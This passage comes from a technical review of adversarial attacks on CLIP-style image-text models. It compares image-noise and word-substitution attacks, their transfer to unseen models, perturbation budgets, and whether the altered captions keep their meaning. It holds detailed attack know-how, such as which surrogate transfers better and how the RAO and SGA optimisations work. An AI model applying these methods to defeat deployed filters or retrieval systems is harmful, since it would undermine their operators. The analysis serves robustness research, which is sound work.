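In Zheng's tests, an attacker without the captions uses a list of category names instead. For each picture, the attacker writes a sentence such as "There is a dog in this photo." for every name, finds the five sentences that CLIP scores as most similar to the clean picture, and changes the picture to make it less similar to them. This requires no knowledge of what the collection contains. With 80 names, it did about as much damage as the separate attack, which also changes the captions, and with 1,000 names it did clearly more. Since the longer list worked better, a large public set of captions might work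 better still.

A real attacker can also get a list of names more easily than permission to edit other people's text. Zheng's group point out that users normally write the text themselves, while systems often collect images automatically. In image retrieval, the joint attack requires the attacker to rewrite a query after the searcher has typed it.

### Differences between text retrieval and image retrieval

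In the Flickr30K tests, the attack success rate (ASR) is higher for image retrieval than for text retrieval under every attack except SGA on CLIP-ViT. Much of the difference arises because each image has five correct captions, and an attack on text retrieval has to push all five down the ranking.

The same asymmetry appears when the attacker changes words. In image retrieval the attacker changes the query, and a single bad replacement can be enough. In text retrieval the attacker changes the captions being searched, and all five of the image's captions have to rank below a wrong one. BERT-Attack's success rates on CLIP-ViT at R@1 are 28.34% for text retrieval and 39.08% for image retrieval. At R@10 the image-retrieval rate is 17.44% and the text-retrieval rate is only 6.81%, because a one-word change rarely pushes all five captions out of the top ten.

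Using more captions to guide the image noise narrows the gap in success rate between the two retrieval tasks. With only the image changed, the gap is 7.7 points under PGD (which uses no captions), 4.0 under Co-Attack (which pushes the image away from one caption) and 1.8 under SGA (which pushes it away from all its captions).

Changing one word does much more damage on MSCOCO, probably because the pool of candidates is larger. BERT-Attack defeats more than half of the searches that CLIP gets right on that dataset. The gap between the tasks is also smaller there, at 2.7 points for CLIP-ViT.

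### Is a ViT harder to attack than a ResNet?

Image-only noise succeeds much more often against CLIP-CNN than against CLIP-ViT, by 15.5 points for text retrieval and 13.6 for image retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference and concluded that a ViT is the more robust image encoder. Changing the text affects the two models almost equally, as one might expect, since both process text with a Transformer.

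But most of the ViT's advantage disappears when the attacker uses a caption as guidance. With Co-Attack's noise and the original captions, Lu and colleagues measured success rates of 87.73% for text retrieval and 91.72% for image retrieval on CLIP-ViT, against 88.12% and 93.69% on CLIP-CNN. Guidance raised the text-retrieval rate by 16.8 points on the ViT and 1.7 on the ResNet. One possible reason is that text-free noise already moves the ResNet's embedding so far that the direction of the move matters less, but none of these studies measured this.

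At R@10, the ViT still has a small advantage of 2.8 points for text retrieval and 4.4 for image retrieval, down from 18.9 and 23.5 without guidance. On MSCOCO, Ren and colleagues even found Co-Attack slightly more successful against the ViT in text retrieval, at 97.86% compared with 96.57%. Choosing a ViT for its resistance to text-free noise would therefore give little protection against an attacker who also has a caption.

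## How much image-only success carries over to a model the attacker cannot inspect?

Image noise computed on one CLIP encoder defeats 70% to 80% of searches on that encoder, but only about 5% to 8% on a different CLIP encoder. These figures are from 2023 and are for simple noise computed without text. Attacks that change both the image and the text have since reached far higher transfer rates, but much of their success comes from a changed word, and few papers report what the image contributes alone.

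### In the first transfer results, the words did nearly all the work

Lu and colleagues, who introduced SGA, were the first to measure transfer systematically across CLIP, ALBEF and TCL. They computed text-free PGD noise and BERT-Attack word changes on one model and tested them on another. The table gives the ASR in percent on Flickr30K at R@1, with text retrieval first and image retrieval second. The budget is 2/255 for the image noise and one word per caption.

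| Surrogate → victim | Image only | Text only | Both, separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 5.36 / 8.44 | 30.40 / 37.43 | 30.78 / 39.76 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 1.10 / 6.60 | 27.12 / 37.44 | 28.34 / 39.43 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 8.96 / 13.21 | 29.33 / 43.17 | 31.17 / 45.23 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 10.34 / 14.65 | 32.69 / 46.11 | 32.82 / 45.49 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 2.50 / 4.93 | 9.59 / 22.64 | 9.59 / 23.25 |
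| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 4.85 / 8.17 | 11.80 / 25.07 | 11.38 / 25.60 |

When attacks built on CLIP-ViT are tested on CLIP-CNN, changing only the text achieves 99% of the success rate of changing both text and image in text retrieval, and 94% in image retrieval. Adding the image noise raises the success rate by 0.38 and 2.33 percentage points, respectively. If the two changes caused failures independently, the combined rates would be about 34.1% and 42.7%. The actual rates are lower, probably because the two changes often cause the same failures. Noise this weak changes the result only when the correct match scores barely higher than the next candidate, and changing a word is often enough to make those matches fail too.

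Word changes transfer almost completely, with a success rate that depends on the victim and hardly at all on the surrogate. For text retrieval, the text-only ASR on CLIP-ViT is 28.34% when the attacker picks the word using CLIP-ViT itself, and between 27% and 30% when the attacker uses one of the other three models. On ALBEF, it is 11.57% when the attacker uses ALBEF itself and between 9% and 12% with the others. Replacing a word changes the caption's meaning, which all four models represent in some way, while image noise follows the gradients of one particular image encoder.

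When image-only attacks are transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, success rates fall to just 0.72% and 1.54% at the looser R@10 cut-off. On MSCOCO, where each query has more candidates, the R@1 rates are somewhat higher, at 7.32% and 11.34%.

### Some of the transfer from ALBEF and TCL may come from resizing

Noise generated using ALBEF seems to fool CLIP-ViT more often than noise generated using CLIP-CNN, which is odd because the two CLIP models share a training method. The noise may not have caused some of those successes.

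ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels, while CLIP takes 224 by 224, so Lu and colleagues shrank images attacked on ALBEF or TCL before giving them to CLIP. The clean test presumably uses photographs resized straight to 224 pixels, which differ slightly from photographs resized to 384 first. If the correct caption scores only slightly higher than another, this difference could reverse their order, and the reversal would count toward the ASR as a successful attack.

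Two patterns in the results fit this explanation. First, how well the noise works on the model it was computed on hardly affects how well it works on CLIP. Lu and colleagues tried five ways of computing image noise on ALBEF, using different parts of its embeddings and, in one case, a caption as guidance. On ALBEF itself, the text-retrieval ASR ranged from 30.76% to 75.50%. On CLIP-ViT, all five gave between 7.1% and 9.0% for text retrieval and between 12.8% and 13.6% for image retrieval. Five versions computed on TCL gave similar results on CLIP-ViT, with 7.1% to 7.9% for text retrieval and 12.8% to 13.8% for image retrieval.

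A larger perturbation budget also does little to improve transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) ran text-free PGD with a budget of 8/255 instead of 2/255, and success rates rose only from 8.96% and 13.21% to 10.67% and 15.82%. But from ALBEF to TCL, which takes images of the same size as ALBEF, they rose from 3.06% and 6.79% to 24.03% and 27.9%.

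CLIP is also easier to disturb than ALBEF or TCL, as the word changes show, so part of the plateau would probably remain without any resizing. Noise from CLIP-CNN, which needs no resizing, makes 1.10% of text searches and 6.60% of image searches fail on CLIP-ViT. If nearly harmless noise affects CLIP-ViT at roughly those rates, resizing could account for up to six to eight points of the transfer from ALBEF in each task. This is an inference from the published figures. Lu and colleagues do not report a direct control, which would resize clean images in the same way, without adding noise, and count how many matches CLIP loses.

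Resizing can also make attacks appear to transfer less well than they do. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens the fine patterns that CLIP is vulnerable to. An attacker who computed the noise at the victim's input size might therefore succeed more often than these figures suggest. The rates between CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN are the most reliable measure of image-only transfer because both models take the same image size.

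### Four ways to make noise less specific to the surrogate

PGD can find noise that depends on details unique to the surrogate. Most transfer methods counter this by computing gradients on varied versions of the image, so that the noise has to work on all of them.

Some older techniques improve transfer between ordinary classifiers, but they help little against CLIP. Momentum, for example, carries part of each update into the next. When Lu and colleagues added it to Co-Attack, the text-retrieval ASR rose from 15.21% to 25.40% from ALBEF to TCL, but only from 23.60% to 24.91% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT.

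**Several captions and image sizes (SGA).** Lu and colleagues found that, of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF after Co-Attack, 40.82% still matched a caption the attacker had not used when tested on CLIP-ViT. SGA, which uses all the captions, lowered the share to 34.67%. It also computes gradients on copies of the image at five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original. In joint attacks from ALBEF to TCL, using five sizes instead of one raised the text-retrieval ASR from 34.04% to 45.94%, and using five captions instead of one raised it from 40.04% to the same figure. The range of sizes covers the reduction from 384 to 224 pixels, so it may help the noise stay effective after resizing.

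**Points along the attack path (DRA and SA-AET).** SGA varies only the current attacked image. Gao and colleagues argue that this still ties the search too closely to the surrogate, and their method, known as DRA, also uses the clean image $x$. At step $k$ it samples five points inside the triangle formed by the clean image, the previous attacked image and the current one:

$$e=\beta x+\gamma x_{k-1}+\eta x_k,\qquad \beta+\gamma+\eta=1.$$

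DRA computes an update at each candidate point, tries each update on the current image, and keeps the point whose update moves the image furthest from its text. It then makes resized copies of that point, as SGA does, and uses their gradients for the actual update. It chooses the replacement word similarly, by its distance from the clean image and the last two attacked ones. SA-AET extends DRA. According to Ren and colleagues, it samples from triangles of clean, past and current images, and computes the attack in a reduced embedding space meant to leave out dimensions that differ between models.

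In SimVLA, Ren and colleagues shorten SGA's pipeline by dropping its last stage, in which the attacker changes the captions a second time. They also choose the word to replace by comparing masked captions with the image instead of with the original caption. Before computing the noise, they delete the word least related to the image from each guiding caption. They then use an existing optimiser to steer the noise towards a region where small changes have little effect on the surrogate's error.

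**Reusing past gradients (RAO).** Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, keep the gradient from every earlier step. Each new step works as follows:

1. The attacker mixes the current and past gradients $g_1,\dots,g_k$ into ten candidate directions $\sum_q \mu_q g_q$, with random weights that add up to 1. Half the candidates use only positive weights. The other half may use negative ones, so they can point away from an earlier gradient.
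2. The attacker moves the image a short way along each candidate and discards any that does no more damage on the surrogate than the clean image.
3. The attacker computes a new gradient at each remaining point and at the current image, adds up all the resulting sign steps, and clips the total to the budget.

The objective pushes the image away from both its original and its changed captions, and towards the changed captions of other images. Cropped, shifted, shrunken and noisy copies of the image add variety.

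RAO uses the same stated setting as SGA, ten steps of 0.5/255, but its steps are much larger in practice. Each one can combine up to eleven sign steps, for a total of 5.5/255, which is more than the full 4/255 range allowed for a pixel. A run can also require more than a hundred gradient calculations, compared with ten for plain PGD.

Shen and colleagues compare the methods as joint attacks at 2/255 on Flickr30K. The table gives the R@1 ASR in percent, text retrieval first.

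| Joint attack | CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | CLIP-ViT → ALBEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Attack | 28.59 / 40.34 | 23.98 / 35.50 | 9.91 / 24.16 |
| SGA | 41.00 / 48.13 | 33.43 / 44.49 | 12.41 / 27.69 |
| DRA | 44.32 / 49.91 | 38.93 / 48.90 | 12.72 / 29.42 |
| SA-AET | 44.70 / 50.66 | 40.12 / 50.48 | 14.29 / 30.52 |
| SimVLA | 55.56 / 64.12 | 52.52 / 60.24 | 22.00 / 42.40 |
| RAO | 83.52 / 84.67 | 62.33 / 69.88 | 32.01 / 49.91 |

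### A better joint attack may only mean a better word

SimVLA shows why these rates are weak evidence of how well the image noise alone transfers. It reports that dropping SGA's second text stage raised the ASR from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT from 32.39% to 35.71% for text retrieval, and from 44.07% to about 48.3% for image retrieval. It attributes the gain to less overfitting, since full SGA pushed the image and text further apart on ALBEF but did less damage on CLIP-ViT. SGA finishes the image noise before the second text stage, so dropping that stage leaves the image unchanged, and the whole gain comes from using a different word in the text.

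The result also does not generalize to every attack. Dropping the same stage changed DRA's text-retrieval ASR from 36.69% to 36.56% and SA-AET's from 37.81% to 38.18%. DRA's result may be due to its last text stage, which already takes the clean image into account.

Ren and colleagues also undid their other changes one at a time, again transferring attacks from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. SimVLA's text-retrieval ASR fell from 52.52% to 41.60% with the older way of choosing the word to replace, and to 45.77% with the second text stage restored. It fell only to 50.67% when the special optimiser was replaced, and to 51.49% without the deletion of unrelated words, the one change that concerns only the image noise. Most of SimVLA's advantage on this pair therefore comes from how it chooses the word to replace.

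### How much does the image contribute to the newer attacks?

Shen and colleagues tested how well RAO transfers from CLIP-ViT to TCL when only the image is changed, only the text is changed, and both are changed. Lu and colleagues had already published the same comparison for SGA. In the table, "independent" is the success rate expected from changing both if the image and text changes caused failures independently, and "sum" is the image-only and text-only rates added together.

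| Attack, surrogate → victim, task | Image only | Text only | Both, measured | Independent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAO, CLIP-ViT → TCL, TR | 13.91% | 20.13% | 33.83% | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| RAO, CLIP-ViT → TCL, IR | 18.71% | 40.38% | 53.00% | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| SGA, CLIP-ViT → TCL, TR | 6.43% | 8.96% | 16.23% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| SGA, CLIP-ViT → TCL, IR | 10.93% | 21.64% | 30.76% | 30.2% | 32.6% |
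| SGA, CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN, TR | 11.24% | 29.89% | 38.76% | 37.8% | 41.1% |
| SGA, CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN, IR | 15.68% | 36.40% | 47.79% | 46.4% | 52.1% |
| SGA, CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT, TR | 3.19% | 26.50% | 31.24% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| SGA, CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT, IR | 9.34% | 37.66% | 42.12% | 43.5% | 47.0% |
| SGA, ALBEF → CLIP-ViT, TR | 10.92% | 27.24% | 33.38% | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| SGA, ALBEF → CLIP-ViT, IR | 16.72% | 36.82% | 44.16% | 47.4% | 53.5% |

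RAO's image noise now accounts for a substantial share of the joint attack's success, though the changed word still contributes more in both tasks. In text retrieval, the noise defeats 13.91% of searches alone and adds 13.70 percentage points when the text is also changed. Either figure is about 40% of the joint rate. In image retrieval, the noise defeats 18.71% of searches alone but adds only 12.62 points when the text is also changed, so its share of the joint rate is between 24% and 35%.

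On the same pair, SGA's image noise already had a similar share, roughly 40% to 45% in text retrieval and 30% to 36% in image retrieval. RAO raised both image-only and text-only success by factors of about 1.7 to 2.2. The image's share changed more in the earlier move from separate to coordinated attacks. In the separate attack on this pair, where the captions were already changed, adding image noise made without using text lowered the text-retrieval ASR by 0.42 points and raised the image-retrieval ASR by 0.53 points.

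Nine of the ten measured joint rates lie within about 2.6 points of the independent estimate. The exception is SGA's image-retrieval result from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, which is 3.2 points below it. When SGA's attack is transferred from ALBEF to TCL, by contrast, the image noise alone defeats 21.18% of text searches and the changed words alone defeat 12.64%, but together they defeat 45.42%, well above the sum of 33.8%. ALBEF and TCL have the same architecture, so noise fitted to the changed captions on one may still fit them on the other.

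When Shen and colleagues removed the reuse of past gradients from RAO's image attack, image-only success fell from 13.91% and 18.71% to 11.59% and 16.60%. When they also removed the altered copies, it fell to 5.27% and 9.12%, so the altered copies appear to matter more than the past gradients. However, these last two figures are identical to those Lu and colleagues published in 2023 for Co-Attack's image noise on this pair. Shen and colleagues may have reused them, in which case the last drop also includes the effect of RAO's different objective.

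RAO's joint attack transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN with 83.52% success in text retrieval, but no image-only rate has been published for it. On TCL, RAO's changed words were about 2.2 times as successful as SGA's. If that ratio held on CLIP-CNN, the changed words alone would defeat very roughly 67% of text searches, and under the independence formula the image noise alone would have to defeat about half to produce the joint rate. Image-only transfer between CLIP encoders may therefore now be several times SGA's 11.24%, but only a direct test could confirm it.

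### Why does transfer work better in one direction?

RAO attacks built on ALBEF make 62.33% of text searches fail on CLIP-ViT, but those built on CLIP-ViT make only 32.01% fail on ALBEF. Shen and colleagues suggest that rates may vary between pairs because the models differ in architecture, training objectives and learned representations. Much of this gap is probably due to CLIP-ViT being more sensitive to word changes, since plain BERT-Attack succeeds about three times as often on CLIP-ViT as on ALBEF, whichever model chose the word to replace. ALBEF may depend less on any one word because its second stage processes image and text together.

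Attacks transfer better from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN than in the other direction. The image noise is the likelier cause, because word changes work almost equally well both ways. SGA's image-only noise defeats 11.24% of text searches from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN and 3.19% in the other direction. Text-free PGD shows the same pattern, with 5.36% and 1.10%. CLIP-CNN is also easier to fool with text-free noise when the attacker has its weights, which suggests that noise from any source moves its embeddings more. An attacker who doesn't know which of the two CLIP encoders a service uses would do better to compute the noise on CLIP-ViT.

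### What does a larger budget add?

How much a larger budget affects image-only transfer depends heavily on the pair of source and target models. The table compares text-free PGD results at 2/255, from Lu and colleagues, with results at 8/255, from Gao and colleagues.

| Surrogate → victim | 2/255, TR / IR | 8/255, TR / IR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 5.36% / 8.44% | 13.03% / 17.43% |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 1.10% / 6.60% | 5.40% / 12.08% |
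| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 8.96% / 13.21% | 10.67% / 15.82% |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 2.50% / 4.93% | 3.13% / 6.48% |
| TCL → ALBEF | 6.15% / 10.78% | 35.77% / 41.67% |

When attacks transfer between CLIP encoders, quadrupling the perturbation budget roughly doubles the success rate or raises it further. The larger budget makes little difference when attacks transfer from CLIP to ALBEF or from ALBEF to CLIP, and both of these transfers involve resizing the image.

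More noise doesn't always strengthen a joint attack. At 8/255, Gao and colleagues measured a 29.89% success rate in text retrieval for the separate attack from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN, slightly less than the 30.40% from changing the words alone. Noise alone succeeds on 13.03% of searches, so the two changes must partly cancel out or fail on the same searches.

Coordinated attacks gain more. Ren and colleagues tested four of them from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT at three budgets:

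| Joint attack | 2/255, TR / IR | 8/255, TR / IR | 16/255, TR / IR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39% / 44.07% | 42.94% / 55.19% | 46.99% / 57.86% |
| DRA | 36.69% / 47.97% | 44.79% / 57.49% | 57.06% / 65.56% |
| SA-AET | 37.81% / 50.48% | 55.21% / 63.56% | 71.25% / 76.61% |
| SimVLA | 52.52% / 60.24% | 63.31% / 70.04% | 72.15% / 77.16% |

SimVLA leads SA-AET by almost 15 points in text retrieval at 2/255 but by less than one point at 16/255. This fits the earlier finding that SimVLA's advantage comes mostly from its adversarial text, which matters less as the noise grows. At 1/255, half the usual pixel budget, SimVLA still reaches 47.61% in text retrieval and 57.96% in image retrieval, which are five and about two points lower than at 2/255.

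Transfer also depends on how the step size changes during the attack. *The Power of Decaying Steps* shrinks the steps as the attack proceeds, which keeps later steps from undoing earlier progress. For attacks transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN with a perturbation budget of 8/255, this raised SGA's text-retrieval ASR from 52.49% to 57.60% and SA-AET's from 69.09% to 73.18%.

*Transform to Transfer* (2026) reports much higher success rates for joint image-and-text attacks at 8/255, still with one changed word per caption. Its attack reaches 95.15% for text retrieval and 96.43% for image retrieval when transferred from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN. It reaches 92.27% and 92.82% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, where image noise alone had reached only 10.67% and 15.82%. The paper's supplement gives only joint results for the new method.

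One changed word is unlikely to explain rates this high, particularly at R@10, where the attack defeats 78.66% of text searches when transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT. SGA's changed words alone defeated 7.52% at that cut-off. Even if the new method's words were twice as effective, the independence formula would imply that the noise alone defeats about three quarters of searches. The true image-only rate could be lower, because the noise and the changed word can together lower a caption's score enough to push it out of the top ten when neither would alone. Still, the plateau near 10% looks like a limit of the older noise rather than of image-only attacks on unseen CLIP models.

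### Does noise transfer between CLIP encoders in zero-shot classification?

There is little evidence on transfer for classification, because the studies of transfer between CLIP-ViT and CLIP-CNN measured retrieval. Their results for attacks on both image and text don't apply to a classifier whose class descriptions the attacker can't change. The image-only results for text retrieval are the closest comparison, because in both tasks CLIP compares an attacked image with unaltered text.

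These retrieval rates can't be converted into a classification rate. A classifier usually has one description per class, so the attacker has to push down one correct text instead of five, which makes the attack easier. But a classifier also has fewer wrong answers than a collection of 5,000 captions, and they are often less similar to the correct one, which makes the attack harder. Which effect is larger would depend on the class list. Noise that rarely changes the uninspected model's answer when the classes are distinct objects might change it more often when they are similar dog breeds.

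On ordinary image classifiers, transfer success can depend heavily on the attack method. *The Power of Decaying Steps* computed pixel noise on a ViT-B/16 classifier and tested it on a ResNet-50, probably with a budget of 16/255. A basic iterative attack fooled the ResNet 18.0% of the time. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and slightly shifted copies of the image, fooled it 91.2% of the time, and adding decaying steps raised that to 93.9%. These rates may not hold for CLIP, because the attacks used a larger budget than most CLIP studies and targeted models trained on fixed labels. Still, the results make it unsafe to infer from weak PGD transfer that a hidden CLIP classifier is secure.

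## Is changing a word a fair comparison with changing pixels?

Most of the joint attacks described so far can change each pixel value by at most 2/255 and replace one word per caption. Only the pixel limit preserves the content. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a change of 2/255, but replacing one word can turn its caption into a caption about a cat. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies limited how many words an attacker could replace but not what the new words could mean. They follow the same rule, so replacing "dog" with "hound" counts the same as replacing it with "cat".

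There is also no fixed way to convert one limit into the other. Ren's group varied each limit while transferring SimVLA, their joint attack, from ALBEF to other models. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1.

| Victim | One word, 2/255 | Two words, 2/255 | One word, 8/255 | One word, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT | 52.52% | 69.33% | 63.31% | 72.15% |
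| CLIP-CNN | 56.69% | 76.56% | 68.34% | 76.20% |
| TCL | 63.65% | 80.40% | 82.82% | 91.04% |

Against CLIP-CNN, replacing a second word raises the success rate about as much as an eightfold increase in the pixel budget. Against TCL, which has the same architecture as ALBEF and is easier to fool with ALBEF's noise, it raises the rate slightly less than a fourfold increase does. Replacing five words brings the rate on CLIP-ViT to 93.87%, but changing five words in a twelve-word caption nearly makes it a different caption.

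### A counted success can be a correct answer

Suppose a gallery contains a photograph of a dog on a beach and another of a cat on a beach. For the query "A dog runs along the beach", CLIP scores the dog photograph 0.30 and the cat photograph 0.25, so it ranks the right one first. The attacker then changes "dog" to "cat" in the query. The dog photograph now scores 0.24 and the cat photograph 0.31, so CLIP ranks the cat photograph first.

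The benchmark still lists the dog photograph as the only right answer, so it counts the attack as successful, even though CLIP answered the new query correctly. If the attacker had written "hound" instead and CLIP had still returned the cat photograph, that would have been a real error.

The same thing can happen in text retrieval. If all five captions of the dog photograph now mention a cat, a caption written for another dog photograph may be the best description left in the collection.

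Let $m$ be the share of counted text successes in which the new caption no longer fits the image. The rate of real errors is then

$$(1-m)\times\text{ASR}.$$

If the text-only ASR is 39%, roughly the figure for image retrieval on CLIP-ViT, and $m$ is one half, the rate of real errors would be 19.5%. An attacker who had to preserve the meaning could do at least that well, because they could still use every successful substitution that preserved it, and a second-best word might work for some of the other captions. For image noise at 2/255, $m$ should be close to zero.

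### How often do word substitutions change the meaning?

Papers on word attacks agree that the altered text should keep its meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced an attack called TextFooler, requires that people give the altered text the same label as the original, judge that it means the same, and find it fluent. *BERT-ATTACK* describes its output as fluent and "semantically-preserved". *MAA* (2025), which applies the method to image-text models, calls the new word "semantic-consistent". Tests with human judges give less favourable results.

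*Robustness in Both Domains*, which studies attacks on CLIP's text encoder, avoids word substitutions because they often change the meaning. It cites a figure of 56.5% from *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which is the average share of film reviews altered by the TextGrad attack to which human annotators did not give the original label. The test was small and involved no images or captions. The attacks targeted models that label a review as positive or negative, and could change up to a quarter of its words. Hou's group took 100 reviews on which both TextGrad and an older attack, BAE-R, had succeeded. Four annotators then labelled the 200 altered texts as positive or negative without seeing the original labels. The corresponding figure for BAE-R was 60.25%.

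The test therefore measured changes in sentiment, which can differ from changes in meaning. Replacing "actor" with "director" changes what a review is about but may leave it just as positive. Hou and colleagues also give no figure for unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary human error. But their attack already used a dictionary to filter out antonyms, and most of the texts it altered still lost their original label.

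*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study, includes the missing baseline. Its 378 participants judged more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine word attacks on sentiment classifiers. They labelled 88.78% of the originals correctly, but only 71.86% of the altered texts and 71.1% of those altered by BERT-Attack. They also rated how well each altered text kept its original meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and the BERT-Attack texts averaged 2.07, close to "somehow". Participants suspected that a computer had altered 63.9% of the BERT-Attack texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals.

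*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a far higher rate. Using human ratings and a probability calculation, it concludes that between 96% and 99% of the successful texts from four attacks did not preserve the meaning. Much of the gap probably comes from the criterion, since a text can change meaning but keep its sentiment. The wording of the question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people may say yes to sentences that differ by only a few words but mean different things, such as two captions that are identical except that one says "dog" and the other "cat".

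These rates can't be applied directly to CLIP captions. Retrieval attacks usually replace one word. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with fewer altered words kept more of their meaning, although the share of correct labels did not depend on how many words were altered. But a review often expresses its sentiment several times, while a caption may name its main object only once, so replacing a single word can change a caption's meaning more.

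### What is known about the altered captions

None of the studies of attacks on CLIP retrieval discussed here appears to have had people judge whether altered captions still fit their images. They rely on automatic measures instead. Ren and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.95 between the original words and their replacements. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because words that appear in similar sentences, such as "dog" and "cat", often have similar embeddings. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) applies another automatic measure, BERTScore, to 5,000 captions altered by Co-Attack and SGA. It attributes the larger changes of meaning to these attacks picking the word that moves the text embedding furthest.

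Another of Ren's tests gives indirect evidence. A defender who was told which word the attacker had changed either deleted it or replaced it with a random string. For SGA transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, this lowered the text-retrieval ASR from 32.39% to no lower than 27.85%, and the image-retrieval ASR from 44.07% to no lower than 39.66%. The attacked images were still in place, which explains part of the remaining ASR. Most of the rest probably came from the loss of the original word, whatever replaced it. A caption without the word "dog" contains less information about the picture, so it would be harder to match even with a perfect retrieval model.

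Ren's group also sent 1,000 attacked image-text pairs to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked whether each pair matched. They report success rates of 45.16% for SimVLA and 19.57% for DRA. Some of these successes may be accurate judgements, since "no match" is the correct answer for a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat. Others may be due to the image noise or the model's ordinary mistakes, and Ren's group give no rate for unaltered pairs.

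SimVLA may be particularly prone to this problem. It replaces the word that most strongly ties the caption to the image, which will often be the main noun. Choosing the word this way gave SimVLA most of its advantage in transfer from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, so part of that advantage may come from captions that no longer describe their pictures.

There is also evidence that CLIP-like models make real errors when a caption is reworded. RAO, an attack by Shen and colleagues, takes replacement words from a list of near-synonyms based on word embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It uses BERT's suggestions only for words missing from that list. Even with this restriction, RAO's word changes alone defeated 20.13% of text searches when transferred from CLIP-ViT to TCL, while plain BERT-Attack defeated 9.69% on the same pair in Ren's tests. RAO also tries replacements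 at every position in the caption, which could explain its higher success rate, and its similarity threshold of 0.4 is lenient. Still, the result makes it unlikely that text attacks work only by changing the meaning. Shen's group acknowledge that people notice the changed words more easily than the changed pixels.

### Character changes as a stricter text budget

An attacker can also be limited to changing characters. The usual measure of the change is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. At a distance of 1, "dog" can become "dkg", which a reader will probably recognise as a typing error.

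Changing even one character can change a word's meaning, as when "boat" becomes "goat". The retrieval tests in *Robustness in Both Domains* therefore forbid changes that create new English words. The rule comes from Chanakya and colleagues, who found that a one-character change could make an image generator draw a different object. Other researchers allow a character to be replaced only by one from a neighbouring key, keep the first and last letters of each word the same, or leave short words unchanged.

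Text attacks still work under the stricter rule. With 1,000 MSCOCO queries and a ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, R@1 for image retrieval fell from 49.11% to 37.31% after one character change and to 30.66% after two. Dividing the drops by clean recall gives a minimum ASR of 24% and 38%. The attack was designed to make each query resemble an unrelated sentence, so one designed only to push the right image out of first place might lower recall further. For comparison, image noise at 2/255 reduced the same model's ImageNet accuracy to 0.0%. The tasks differ, but both budgets, unlike the one-word budget, are designed to leave the right answer unchanged.

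Dyrmishi and colleagues left character changes out of their study because readers easily spot them and spelling checkers can often reverse them. If "dog" were changed to "dkg", a spelling checker could correct it before CLIP processes the text, but it would not catch a change to "cat".

### Who controls the image and who controls the text?

A budget also matters only if the attacker can reach the input that it covers.

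| System | Who supplies the image | Who supplies the text | What an outside attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classifier | the user or an uploader | the operator | the image |
| Photo search by written query | uploaders, or a program that collects pictures | the searcher | the attacker's own pictures |
| Image-to-caption search | the person making the query | the operator or contributors | the query image, or the attacker's own captions |
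| A check that a picture and its caption match | the uploader | the uploader | both |

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, argue for attacking images because attackers cannot reach the text that users type. They also say that small pixel changes do not affect what people see, whereas replacing words "inevitably" leads to errors in meaning. "Inevitably" is too strong, since "hound" can replace "dog", but attackers cannot reach users' text in the first two systems in the table.

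The same paper acknowledges that this argument is limited, because adding noise to a whole image requires access to the digital file. Someone who wants to fool a camera cannot adjust each pixel of the scene and would need something like a printed patch.

People who upload pictures often write the captions too, but controlling both does not make the benchmark's joint attack realistic for photo search. In photo search, CLIP compares the picture with the searcher's query, and the uploader's caption affects the ranking only if the search engine also indexes it. In image-to-caption search, contributors can alter their own captions, but the benchmark lets the attacker alter every caption in the collection.

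Control of both the image and the text matters most when a system scores the uploaded pair itself, as when dataset builders use CLIP to discard pictures whose captions do not match. An attacker would usually want such a filter to accept a mismatched pair, which means raising its score. Co-Attack and SGA instead lower the score of a matching pair, but an uploader who wanted a low score could write a wrong caption. Published success rates for joint attacks are therefore weak evidence about how vulnerable these filters are, even though joint control is most realistic there.

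*Robustness in Both Domains* considers a CLIP-based filter for unsafe images whose text query contains altered characters. The operator normally writes that query, so an outsider would need access to the operator's system to change it. Someone trying to get an unsafe image past the filter could more easily alter the image.

### Which test answers which question?

A joint attack is the right test for the worst case over both inputs. If $L$ measures the damage, $\delta$ is the image noise and $t'$ is any permitted version of the text $t$, then

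$$\max_{\delta,\,t'}L(x+\delta,t')\;\ge\;\max_{\delta}L(x+\delta,t),$$

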